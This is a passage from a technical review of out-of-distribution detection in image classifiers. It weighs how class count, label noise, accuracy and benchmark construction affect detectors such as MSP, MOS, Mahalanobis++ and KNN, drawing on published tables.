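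The difference is much larger in Morteza and Li's simulation. A detector with access to the OOD distribution could compare the ID and OOD densities directly. The term −½‖x‖² would cancel, and FPR95 at r = 10 would be almost zero with either 10 or 100 classes. The simulated data are almost perfectly separable in both cases, so detection gets worse with more classes because it relies on ID density alone.

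Li and colleagues recommend developing methods that estimate the probability that an input is OOD. Such an estimate requires an assumption about the OOD data, however, and the learnability results show that no single assumption will suit every case. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, though it does not remove the mismatch.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes its findings as complementary to the earlier work. It also finds a gap between oracles and ordinary detectors, on different benchmarks, but it traces one very poor result to a mistake in building a benchmark. The supposed OOD set included a class the model had been trained on. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%, so an error that looks fundamental may sometimes come from faulty test data.

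## Experiments that change one property of the training data

The number of classes in the Gaussian model can increase without any two classes becoming more alike. This is difficult to achieve with real images, but some researchers have varied the number of classes or the share of wrong labels while keeping other properties fixed. Others have kept the dataset fixed and varied the classifier, which helps show how much of the apparent effect of harder data comes from lower accuracy or different training.

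### From 50 to 1,000 classes

Huang and Li's *MOS* covers the widest range of class counts. They drew random subsets of ImageNet-1k with 50 to 1,000 classes, took 700 training images per class, and trained a ResNetv2-101 network. The OOD images were plants from iNaturalist (a collection of species photographs), natural scenes from SUN and Places, and surface patterns from Textures. They chose the plant and scene categories by hand to avoid any overlap with ImageNet-1k.

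In this experiment, MSP's FPR95 rose from 17% to 77% averaged over the four OOD sets, and from 21.02% to 63.36% on the plants alone. A shortage of training data can't explain these increases, because the total number of training images grew from 35,000 to 700,000 as the number of classes increased.

In a second version, Huang and Li fixed the total at 35,000 images, which left 35 per class in the largest subset. FPR95 then rose even more steeply, from 14.45% to 88.02% on Places. Both versions use 700 images per class at 50 classes, so comparing them gives a rough estimate of how much the amount of data per class matters. On the plants, FPR95 rose by 42 points in the first version and by 57 in the second. Cutting the images per class from 700 to 35 therefore added about 14 points, a third of the rise in the first version.

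The rise in the first version still has several possible causes. One is that larger subsets contain more look-alike classes. For any class in a subset, the chance that its closest look-alike is also included is 5% with 50 classes, 50% with 500 and 100% with all 1,000. Another possible cause is a drop in accuracy, which almost certainly occurred as the number of classes grew. The full 1,000-class network classified 75.2% of images correctly, and 50 mostly dissimilar classes are much easier to tell apart.

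Huang and Li report that all their experiments used networks pretrained on the whole of ImageNet-1k, and that in the main experiments they retrained only the last layer. The 50-class classifier would therefore have had features shaped by the other 950 classes. Li and colleagues' example of cats and dogs suggests that training on more classes can teach a network features that help it detect novel inputs. Classifiers that share the same pretrained features don't gain this benefit from additional classes, so the rise might be smaller for networks trained from scratch.

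### Grouping similar classes

Huang and Li's remedy divides the classes into groups of related ones and gives each group its own softmax. They used the eight top-level categories of ImageNet, such as animals, plants and artifacts. Each group also gets an extra class called "others". In training, a photograph of a beagle has the label "beagle" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven groups, so the network learns what lies outside each group without needing any OOD images. The detection score, Minimum Others Score or MOS, is

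MOS(x) = −minₖ pₖ(others)

where pₖ(others) is the probability of "others" in group k. An ID image should have a low "others" probability in its own group, while an OOD image should have a high one in all eight. If the beagle's lowest value is 0.02 and an unfamiliar object's lowest value is 0.80, their scores are −0.02 and −0.80.

This design avoids much of the dispersal problem. If the network splits the probability between beagle and foxhound within the animal group, "others" still receives almost none, so the image keeps a high score.

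Huang and Li compared MOS with five existing scores on the full set of 1,000 classes. One of these, KL matching, measures how far an image's softmax probabilities are from the average probabilities for each class. The first five columns of numbers show FPR95.

| Score | Plants | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.7% | 80.0% | 81.4% | 82.7% | 77.0% | 79.3% |
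| ODIN | 62.7% | 71.7% | 76.3% | 81.3% | 73.0% | 82.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.3% | 88.4% | 89.8% | 52.2% | 81.7% | 62.0% |
| Energy | 64.9% | 65.3% | 73.0% | 80.9% | 71.0% | 82.7% |
| KL matching | 27.4% | 67.5% | 72.6% | 49.7% | 54.3% | 83.8% |
| MOS | 9.3% | 40.6% | 49.5% | 60.4% | 40.0% | 90.1% |

MOS had the best average by a wide margin, and the grouped network was almost as accurate as the ordinary one, at 75.16% compared with 75.20%. KL matching and Mahalanobis both did better than MOS on textures. Mahalanobis had an AUROC of 46.3% on the plants, which is worse than guessing, although it had done well in Lee and colleagues' test with CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

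MOS was also less sensitive to the number of classes. Between 50 and 1,000 classes, its FPR95 on the plants rose by less than 5 points, compared with 42 points for MSP. MOS's FPR95 still rose by 39 points on Places when the total number of images was fixed, so grouping doesn't make up for a severe shortage of examples.

Huang and Li also tried other ways of forming the groups, and the results give indirect evidence about class similarity. When they assigned the 1,000 classes to eight groups at random, average FPR95 was 68.3%, compared with 40.0% for the groups based on ImageNet's categories. The number of classes and groups was the same, and accuracy differed by only about one point. But random assignment often puts similar-looking classes in different groups. If beagles and foxhounds are separated, the foxhound's group must label a beagle as "others", so the network has to make the fine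 distinction that grouping was supposed to avoid.

The 28-point difference therefore suggests that similarity between classes matters even when the number of classes is fixed. The comparison is imperfect because the random groups had 125 classes each, while the category groups varied in size. Random groups still did better than MSP, so the "others" class seems to help somewhat even when the classes are grouped at random. Very small groups removed the benefit. With 789 groups based on the ImageNet hierarchy, FPR95 was 81.4%, which was worse than for MSP.

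### The same images with 20 or 100 labels

Keeping the same images and changing only the labels tests the effect of class count more directly. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100 with its 100 ordinary classes and again with those classes merged into 20 broader groups. The paper is mainly about label noise, but both training sets here had clean labels. They tested 20 post-hoc detectors on seven OOD datasets, including digits, textures, food and satellite images, and took the median AUROC over the seven. For each detector and training set, they reported the best result from 18 classifiers, which covered three network designs, three random starting points and two stopping times.

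Averaging those best results over the 20 detectors gives the following figures.

| Training set | Classes | Training images per class | Average of the best AUROCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-100, broad groups | 20 | 2,500 | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary classes | 100 | 500 | 80.7% |

Increasing the number of classes fivefold, from 20 to 100, made almost no difference. Twelve detectors got slightly worse and eight got better, and MSP fell by only 0.7 points. Moving from CIFAR-10 to the 20 broad groups only doubled the number of classes but led to a ten-point drop. The content of CIFAR-100's images, or how its categories relate to one another, seems to contribute more to its difficulty in this test than the number of labels does.

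The 100 finer labels add similar-looking classes and leave fewer images per class, but they may also help the network learn more useful features, and these opposite effects could have cancelled out. The OOD images were mostly very different from CIFAR-100, and more similar ones might have given a different result. Taking the best of 18 classifiers could also hide larger losses in typical ones. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute all of the rise that Huang and Li found to the number of classes.

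*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent effect either. The study used three datasets of electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. Each dataset has four classes, such as moving or imagining moving the left hand, the right hand or the feet. For each participant, the researchers trained a network on three classes, treated the fourth as OOD, and tested seven detectors. They then compared the results with those of networks trained on only two classes.

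The difference between training on two classes and training on three was not statistically significant in 17 of the 21 comparisons. On a dataset with 12 participants, the energy score did better with two classes. On the largest dataset, with 62 participants, the energy score, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles (which combine several separately trained networks) all did better with three. Dropping a class also removed a third of the training data, which may be why three classes sometimes worked better.

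This is a weak test of class count, since it covers only the step from two to three. The detectors also could not get much worse, since their median AUROCs with three training classes ranged from 47% to 74%. These were low because EEG signals are noisy and the network's predictions are often uncertain even for movements it was trained on. Within each dataset, most detectors worked better for participants whose movements the network classified well. For Monte Carlo dropout on the largest dataset, the rank correlation between classification performance and OOD detection performance was 0.83.

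### Wrong labels in the training data

In their main experiments, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels but kept the images and the number of classes the same. They used a version of CIFAR-10 in which three paid annotators had relabelled each image. Taking the majority answer gave 9% wrong labels, taking one answer at random gave 17%, and choosing a wrong answer whenever an annotator had given one gave 40%. The researchers also used noisy labels for CIFAR-100 and for Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs from shopping websites. For each set of human errors, they made two artificial versions with the same error rate. One reproduced how often annotators confused each pair of classes, and the other spread the errors uniformly across classes and images. Including the clean sets, they had 22 training sets, on which they trained 396 classifiers, and they always tested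 with clean labels.

Even when only 9% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong, the median AUROC over all classifiers and detectors fell by more than 5 points. The table gives the best AUROC for five of the 20 detectors when the training labels contain human errors. KNN measures the distance from an image's features to those of the nearest training images. GRAM compares the correlations between an image's features, at many layers of the network, with the range seen in the training data.

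| Detector | Clean labels | 9% wrong | 17% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3% | 85.2% | 85.1% | 82.5% |
| MaxLogit | 91.3% | 84.8% | 88.8% | 83.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1% | 87.9% | 92.4% | 86.7% |
| KNN | 93.6% | 90.1% | 87.7% | 86.3% |
| GRAM | 94.5% | 89.5% | 88.8% | 88.6% |

The decline is uneven, probably because each figure is the best of 18, but every detector in the table lost at least 5 points by the highest noise level. The detectors that measured distances between features generally held up better than those that used logits or probabilities. GRAM had the best record over all the training sets, but it worked best with a convolutional network and often did worse than guessing with the two other network designs.

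Wrong labels also make a classifier less accurate, which may explain some of the decline in OOD detection, but not all of it. At the same label error rate, human, class-dependent and uniform noise led to similar accuracy, yet uniform noise usually harmed OOD detection the most. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that human errors cluster in particular classes and kinds of image, so the network can stay confident about the rest, while uniform errors have no such pattern to learn and lower its confidence on all images.

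The researchers also split the ID test images into those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified. MSP separated the correctly classified images from OOD images well. For the misclassified images, its median AUROC was about 50%, which is no better than chance, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. Most of the other detectors did little better, and only four had a median of 60% or more.

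In a final test with networks pretrained on ImageNet, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues added uniform noise to the labels of bird species and aircraft models and used held-out species and models as OOD data. The AUROC fell with more noise and with OOD classes closer to the training classes, which suggests that each property adds to the other's effect.

### One dataset, many classifiers

If lower accuracy causes much of the decline on harder datasets, more accurate classifiers should detect OOD inputs better on the same dataset. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found strong support for this in *Open-Set Recognition*. Open-set recognition combines ordinary classification with the detection of new classes. In the usual tests, researchers train a network on some classes of a dataset and treat the others as unknown. Across these tests, which range from MNIST to TinyImageNet, accuracy on the known classes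 correlated at 0.95 with the AUROC for detecting unknown ones.

But that figure compares different datasets, so it would be high even if image difficulty affected accuracy and detection separately. Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet experiment avoids this by testing many networks trained on the same 1,000 classes. It uses two sets of 1,000 unknown classes, one close to the training classes in ImageNet's hierarchy and one distant. The correlation was 0.88 for the close set and 0.63 for the distant one. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both sets, although these networks differ in size as well as accuracy.

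They also improved the training with longer runs, more varied image augmentation, and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty. The table compares AUROCs for MSP after this training with those reported in earlier papers for the same type of network.

| Dataset | Known classes | Earlier MSP | MSP with better training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
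| SVHN | 6 | 88.6% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 67.7% | 90.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 57.7% | 82.7% |

The gap between MNIST and TinyImageNet shrank from 40 points to 16 without any change to the data or the score, so about 60% of the apparent effect of the harder dataset disappeared. The earlier figures came from another research group, so differences in code may explain part of the improvement.

Better training also closed the gap on TinyImageNet between MSP and ARPL+CS, a more elaborate method that trains with artificially generated "confusing" examples. The published AUROC for ARPL+CS was 78.2%, 20 points higher than the earlier MSP figure. After Vaze and colleagues gave both methods the improved training, ARPL+CS reached 82.5% and MSP 82.7%. A reader comparing the earlier figures would have concluded that harder data needs a more complicated detector.

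In the same study, increasing the number of unknown ImageNet classes in the OOD data from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the AUROC by only about 0.6 points, while replacing distant unknown classes with close ones lowered it by 5 to 6 points.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 pretrained ImageNet-1k classifiers on unknown classes from ImageNet-21k. For each classifier, they ranked the unknown classes by the average confidence it assigned to them and used the ranking to build 11 tests of increasing difficulty. At most difficulty levels, the rank correlation between classification accuracy and detection AUROC was 0.60 to 0.73. Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, it fell to between 0.34 and 0.43, so accuracy is a poorer guide to choosing between good modern networks.

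Most of the unknown classes appeared at every level of difficulty, depending on the classifier. A class that is hard for one network can be easy for another, even though both learned the same 1,000 classes. The viceroy butterfly was one of the exceptions. It closely resembles the monarch butterfly, which is an ImageNet-1k class, and every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

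The study also found mixed evidence for using MaxLogit on datasets with many classes. Replacing MSP with MaxLogit made OOD detection worse for most of the 525 classifiers. It helped some considerably, especially vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and the best combination in the study was a large vision transformer with MaxLogit. ODIN improved detection for most classifiers but worsened it for others. Galil and colleagues built a new set of tests for every combination of classifier and score, so the scores were not tested on exactly the same OOD classes. Even so, the better score varied between networks trained on the same classes.

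These 525 networks differed in design, size and sometimes pretraining data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) held these fixed by using 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. It tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight OOD datasets. Up to the accuracy of the standard network, 76.2%, the average AUROC tended to rise with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08, and over all the networks it was close to zero.

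Most of the low-accuracy networks had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. In one series, as the alterations grew larger, accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2% and average AUROC fell from 88.9% to 74.5%. This 14-point drop in AUROC is larger than the gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the label-noise study, even though the training classes stayed the same. Lower accuracy can't account for the whole drop, because adversarial training also changes the logits in other ways.

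At the upper end, some methods that improve accuracy made OOD detection worse. Strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images, compressed the features and narrowed the range of the largest logits, which made ID and OOD images harder to tell apart. Huang and Li had similarly found that retraining more layers of their network raised accuracy but sometimes harmed OOD detection.

Krumpl and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributed to differences in AUROC. The type of OOD data, from near-OOD classes to digits and artificial patterns, accounted for 34% of the variance. The particular pairing of training method and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either did alone. SCALE, a detector that rescales the features according to their activation pattern, had the best average rank, but it and several other leading detectors worked best on the standard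 network. GRAM's performance varied less across training methods. The study covers only one network design in detail, although a smaller check with vision transformers supported its main findings.

Accuracy is an even less reliable guide to how well a classifier's errors can be detected. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 523 ImageNet classifiers, using MSP to rank their predictions. In some families of networks, the more accurate members were better at separating right predictions from wrong ones, and in others they were worse. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate overall than ViT-B/32-SAM, a small vision transformer. But no threshold could raise the accuracy of EfficientNet-V2-XL's accepted predictions above 95%, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% whenever it answered fewer than half of the inputs.

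Of the training methods in this study, distillation, which trains a network to imitate another's outputs, improved error detection the most. In the same researchers' OOD study, it also gave the largest gains at most of the harder levels. Both results are for ImageNet alone, so the complexity of the training data can't explain such differences between training methods.

### How much of the decline is lower accuracy?

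The split between correct and wrong predictions makes a rough estimate possible. AUROC counts pairs of inputs, so the figure for all ID inputs is a weighted average of the figures for the two groups. With a for the classifier's accuracy,

AUROC(all ID) = a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong)

If a detector separates OOD inputs from correctly classified inputs better than from misclassified ones, a harder dataset lowers its AUROC simply by causing more misclassifications. Krumpl and colleagues measured both kinds of separation on ImageNet, along with how well each detector separates correct predictions from wrong ones.

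| Detector | Right against wrong predictions | Right predictions against OOD | Wrong predictions against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| KNN | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Extra mistakes should therefore hurt MSP considerably and GRAM hardly at all. The tradeoff is that GRAM is useless for error detection, the task at which MSP does best.

The formula can account for the whole difference in AUROC between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in Hendrycks and Gimpel's original results with SUN as OOD data. The classifiers' error rates were 5.0% on CIFAR-10 and 20.7% on CIFAR-100. If MSP separates mistakes from OOD images with an AUROC of 68% on both datasets, as it did on ImageNet, the extra mistakes alone would lower the overall AUROC from 95% to 90.5%, slightly below the observed 91%.

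The same explanation cannot fully explain the larger drop, from 94.1% to 70.4%, that Liang and colleagues found with another network and TinyImageNet as OOD data. If error rates were similar and MSP separated misclassified images from OOD images no better than chance, the AUROC would have fallen only to about 87%. The other 16 points must come from poorer separation between correctly classified images and OOD images, or from misclassified images with even lower MSP scores than the OOD images.

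The large rise in FPR95 that Huang and Li report depends heavily on the metric. At 1,000 classes, the network misclassified 24.8% of ID images. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images rejects only 5%, so it must accept at least about 80% of those mistakes. If OOD images have the same distribution of MSPs as the mistakes, FPR95 must also be at least about 80%, close to the observed 77%. A classifier with 97% accuracy could reject all its mistakes and still accept 95% of ID images. Falling accuracy could therefore produce most of the rise from 17% to 77%, with no other change in how well MSP works.

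Classification errors alone don't seem to explain MSP's poor results. If MSP had separated every correctly classified image from the OOD images and done no better than chance on the misclassified ones, its AUROC would have been 87.6%, but it was 79.3%. An accuracy of 75% also doesn't force FPR95 to be so high. The grouped network made almost the same number of classification errors, and its FPR95 was 40% with MOS as the score.

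## Comparisons of the same OOD detectors on small and large benchmarks

By comparing detectors across benchmarks, we can test whether the one that performs best on small images also does so on large ones, although we can't isolate a cause the way we could in a controlled experiment.

### Early tests on large datasets

In *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-18 networks on half the classes of two large datasets, 500 from ImageNet-1k and 217 from Places-434, a scene dataset. They tested each network on random noise, images from the other dataset, and the held-out classes, which were meant to be the hardest to detect because they come from the same source as the training images.

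They compared six scores: MSP, MSP with a separate threshold for each class, ODIN, the Mahalanobis score for the last layer, a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around the training features) and OpenMax (which models the most extreme training examples of each class). They also trained the networks in three ways: ordinary training; one-vs-rest training, which gives each class its own yes-or-no output; and background training, which adds images from outside the ID classes and trains the network to favour no class for them. The table gives AUROCs for three of the scores.

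| Score and training | ImageNet, Places as OOD | ImageNet, held-out classes | Places, ImageNet as OOD | Places, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ordinary | 82.3% | 78.5% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| MSP, background | 91.0% | 79.5% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| ODIN, ordinary | 90.6% | 85.2% | 49.9% | 47.4% |
| ODIN, background | 95.7% | 85.6% | 91.2% | 64.3% |
| Mahalanobis, ordinary | 59.2% | 68.9% | 69.3% | 71.4% |
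| Mahalanobis, background | 40.3% | 60.8% | 48.5% | 66.0% |

With ordinary training, ODIN was the best of the six scores on ImageNet but no better than guessing on Places. On held-out classes, Mahalanobis was the worst score for ImageNet and the best for Places. Both datasets are large, so scale alone can't explain this reversal. The Places network was much less accurate than the ImageNet network (55% compared with 78%). Roady and colleagues connect the weakness of the output-based scores to that low accuracy.

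They conclude that special training helps less as the data become more complex and the OOD inputs get closer. Background training raised MSP's AUROC on ImageNet by 8.7 points when the OOD images came from Places, but by only 1.0 point when they came from held-out classes. However, the background images for the ImageNet network also came from Places, so its training had already included scenes like those in the test. The small gain on held-out classes may reflect a mismatch between the background images and the test images, which could also happen with a small dataset.

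The evidence for MaxLogit also came from large datasets. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, it beat MSP by 0.14 AUROC points on CIFAR-10 but by about 10 on Places365. More than half of the Places365 gain came from one of the five OOD sets, computer-generated blobs, where the AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On the OOD set closest to Places365, 69 scene categories absent from it, the AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%. The average gain was 2 points on ImageNet, which has almost three times as many classes as Places365, so MaxLogit's advantage didn't simply grow with the number of classes.

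MaxLogit's advantage over MSP was clearer for photographs that contain several known objects at once. The softmax used in MSP makes classes compete for probability even when more than one label is correct. On MS-COCO, a dataset of such photographs, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 90.3%, and MSP's was 19.6 points lower.

### Sixteen pairs of small datasets

Rankings can also change when all the images are small. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis on 16 dataset pairs, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID data. All images were 32 × 32 pixels, every network was a ResNet-34, and no method used OOD data for tuning in the main comparison. ODIN ran without its input perturbation because there is no principled way to choose its size without OOD examples.

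None of the three detectors won on every pair. Mahalanobis came closest, beating MSP on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12. But five of its 12 wins over ODIN were on SVHN, by less than one AUROC point each.

Swapping the ID and OOD datasets reversed the ranking of the three detectors. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the AUROC was 89.7% for Mahalanobis, 86.7% for MSP and 85.6% for ODIN. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, it was 78.5% for ODIN, 78.1% for MSP and 75.3% for Mahalanobis. Both tests use the same images, so image size and image source cannot explain the change. The ID data in the second test have more classes, more similar classes and fewer images per class.

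Tajwar and colleagues then tested the effect of training set size by keeping only 10% of each ID training set. Mahalanobis now beat ODIN on only 3 of the 16 pairs. They attribute the change to the covariance matrix, which takes many examples to estimate. The last layer of a ResNet-34 normally has 512 features, so the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, but the reduced CIFAR training sets contain only 5,000 images.

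The classifiers also got worse, with accuracy on CIFAR-100 falling from 79% to 37%, so the covariance matrix may not be the only cause of Mahalanobis's decline. Two of Mahalanobis's three remaining wins were with SVHN as OOD data, where it led ODIN by 34 points with CIFAR-10 as ID data and by 30 with CIFAR-100. Counting wins would favor ODIN for small training sets, but Mahalanobis was much better at detecting inputs as different from the ID data as SVHN's house numbers.

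Two toy datasets show that geometry alone can reverse the ranking of two OOD detectors, MSP from a linear classifier and distance to the nearest training point. Each dataset has two ID classes in a plane, which both the linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier separate perfectly.

In one dataset, the ID classes form tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD points cluster around (6.5, 6.5). The decision boundary runs between the two ID clusters, and a linear classifier becomes more confident farther from its boundary. The OOD points are about three times as far from the boundary as the ID points, so MSP is higher for every OOD point than for any ID point. Its AUROC is therefore 0%, compared with 100% for the nearest-point distance.

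In the other dataset, most ID points lie on two circles around (−5, −5) and (8, 8), but six from one class are near (−0.8, −0.8). The OOD points surround the origin, between the two classes. They are close to the decision boundary, so MSP has an AUROC of 100%. But they are also close to those six ID points, while the points on the circles are widely spaced. Many OOD points are therefore closer to a training point than ID points are, and the distance score has an AUROC of only 32.5%.

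Tajwar and colleagues infer that neither type of score can be best in general. The second toy example is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the failure comes from one way of measuring distance. The AUROC rises to 100% if the distance to the nearest point is replaced with the smallest average distance to the points of any one class. Neither toy example uses the Mahalanobis score.

### How the Mahalanobis score failed and recovered

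The Mahalanobis score did well in its original CIFAR-10 tests and badly in the first ImageNet tests, including Huang and Li's. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried it with 1,000 classes, their program returned errors instead of scores because the covariance matrix was nearly singular.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 methods, shows the decline most clearly. It includes ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k. The table gives AUROCs for near-OOD inputs.

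| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 80.3% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 58.7% | 61.9% | 55.4% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 80.2% | 82.6% | 77.0% |

Most of the decline occurs between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have the same image size. The further decline from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-1k, which has ten times as many classes and much larger images, is only 3 points.

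The relative Mahalanobis score, a 2021 modification, avoids most of this decline. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features, regardless of class, and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class. The result measures how unusual an input is for its nearest class beyond how unusual it is for the dataset as a whole. The added Gaussian is a rough substitute for the OOD density that the detector in Morteza and Li's simulation lacked.

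In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) looked for the cause of the failure by comparing networks trained for the same 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used NINCO, a set of OOD images cleaned of ID objects. The Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy, but only 31.3% with ViT-B/16, a transformer with 84.5% accuracy. The number of classes can't explain this difference because it was the same for both networks.

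They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If features followed a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, as the score assumes, the vectors of one class would all have nearly the same length. This was roughly true for the ViT. With SwinV2-B, lengths varied widely within and between classes, and images with short feature vectors received familiar-looking scores whether they were ID or OOD.

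The algebra shows how this can happen. If the features are rescaled so that their covariance is the identity matrix, the squared distance from an input x to a class mean μ is

‖x − μ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·μ + ‖μ‖²

SwinV2-B has 1,024 features, and after this rescaling the average squared distance from a training image to its class mean is also 1,024. If a class mean has length 10, an input whose features are all zero has a squared distance of only 100 from that mean, so the input looks far more typical of the class than most of the class's own images. Pictures with little variation, such as a single block of colour, often produce small features. SwinV2-B failed 10 of 17 simple tests with synthetic images, meaning that it accepted at least 10% of the images in each of those 10 tests as ID.

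Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance and the distances:

ĥ(x) = h(x) / ‖h(x)‖

This removed all 10 failures and lowered SwinV2-B's FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. Over 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, the average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and 41 of the models improved. Two of the three exceptions were ViTs trained with the same recipe as the ViT-B/16, whose feature lengths already matched the score's assumption. This supports the diagnosis, since the repair helped models with the fault but not these two, which lacked it.

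Müller and Hein's averages show a slightly larger gain on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, although they report smaller gains on CIFAR-100 and suggest that the fault is milder on small datasets. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 over eight models fell by 8.4 points, from 52.5% to 44.1%, compared with 7.6 points on ImageNet. The sets of models differ, so the comparison is rough, but variable feature length seems to be a property of particular networks more than of large datasets. One extra line of code could repair much of what looked like a failure of distance scores at large scale.

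### Why ImageNet sometimes looks easier than CIFAR

The most direct evidence against the idea that larger datasets are harder comes from *OpenOOD*, the predecessor of OpenOOD v1.5. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran 35 methods from several related fields and concluded that the CIFAR benchmarks were no easier than ImageNet. They called this surprising and did not explain it.

The claim holds for far-OOD inputs. Of 13 detectors that needed no special training, 11 had a higher far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and all 13 did better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. For near-OOD inputs, only three did better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and those three had done poorly on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs below 67%.

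The choice of OOD images accounts for part of this pattern. The far-OOD images for ImageNet were originally textures, handwritten digits and house numbers, which have little in common with detailed photographs. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues dropped the digits and house numbers and moved iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, a set of general photographs, from the near-OOD group to the far-OOD group. The new near-OOD group consisted of NINCO and SSB-hard, which contains 980 ImageNet categories outside the 1,000 training classes. Both versions of the benchmark used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

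| Score | ImageNet near-OOD, 2022 | ImageNet near-OOD, 2023 | ImageNet far-OOD, 2022 | ImageNet far-OOD, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 69.3% | 76.0% | 86.2% | 85.2% |
| KNN | 80.8% | 71.1% | 98.0% | 90.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 68.3% | 55.4% | 94.0% | 74.3% |

In the near-OOD columns, KNN leads MSP by 11.5 points in 2022 and trails it by 4.9 points in 2023. The two versions therefore rank these detectors in opposite order, even though both use ImageNet as the ID dataset. Some of the change may come from the code instead of the images. The Mahalanobis score's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose from 66.5% to 84.2% between the versions, although the OOD datasets had hardly changed. The 2022 study also ran each method only once.

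The 2023 version also defines far-OOD in a way that favours ImageNet. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD datasets by content. They found this too ambiguous for a dataset as diverse as ImageNet, so they sorted its OOD datasets by how well detectors performed on them. The far-OOD datasets for ImageNet are therefore those on which detectors performed well, so a high far-OOD AUROC is partly a result of the sorting.

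Detection can be easier on a benchmark with larger images and more classes, even with the same network design. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. ImageNet-200 has twice as many classes, but MSP had higher AUROCs on it, at 83.3% for near-OOD and 90.1% for far-OOD, compared with 80.3% and 77.8% on CIFAR-100. ImageNet-200 also has more than twice as many training images per class, and the network was more accurate on it, at 86.4% compared with 77.3%.

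The difference in accuracy explains only some of this gap. In the ImageNet tests by Krumpl and colleagues, MSP's AUROC was 23 points lower when separating OOD images from misclassified images than from correctly classified ones. At that rate, the extra mistakes on CIFAR-100 would lower AUROC by about 2 points, which would explain most of the 3-point near-OOD gap but little of the 12-point far-OOD gap. The rest could come from the larger images, the additional training data or the different OOD sets.

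Using OOD classes from the same dataset as the ID classes removes differences in image style. Yang and colleagues ran four such tests, and the results followed the usual order again. MSP's AUROC was 96.2% with six MNIST digits as ID classes, 85.3% with six CIFAR-10 classes, 81.0% with 50 CIFAR-100 classes and 73.0% with 20 TinyImageNet classes. TinyImageNet was the hardest despite having fewer than half as many ID classes as CIFAR-100, so the number of classes again does not determine the difficulty.

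### Which rankings carry over

Detectors can keep the same ranking even if every AUROC falls, so the rankings need a separate check. In the 2023 results, 19 post-hoc detectors have results on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1k. Of these, KNN had the best near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 but ranked 15th on ImageNet-1k. The top detector on ImageNet-1k was ASH, which removes many of the network's activations and adjusts the rest. It ranked 16th on CIFAR-10.

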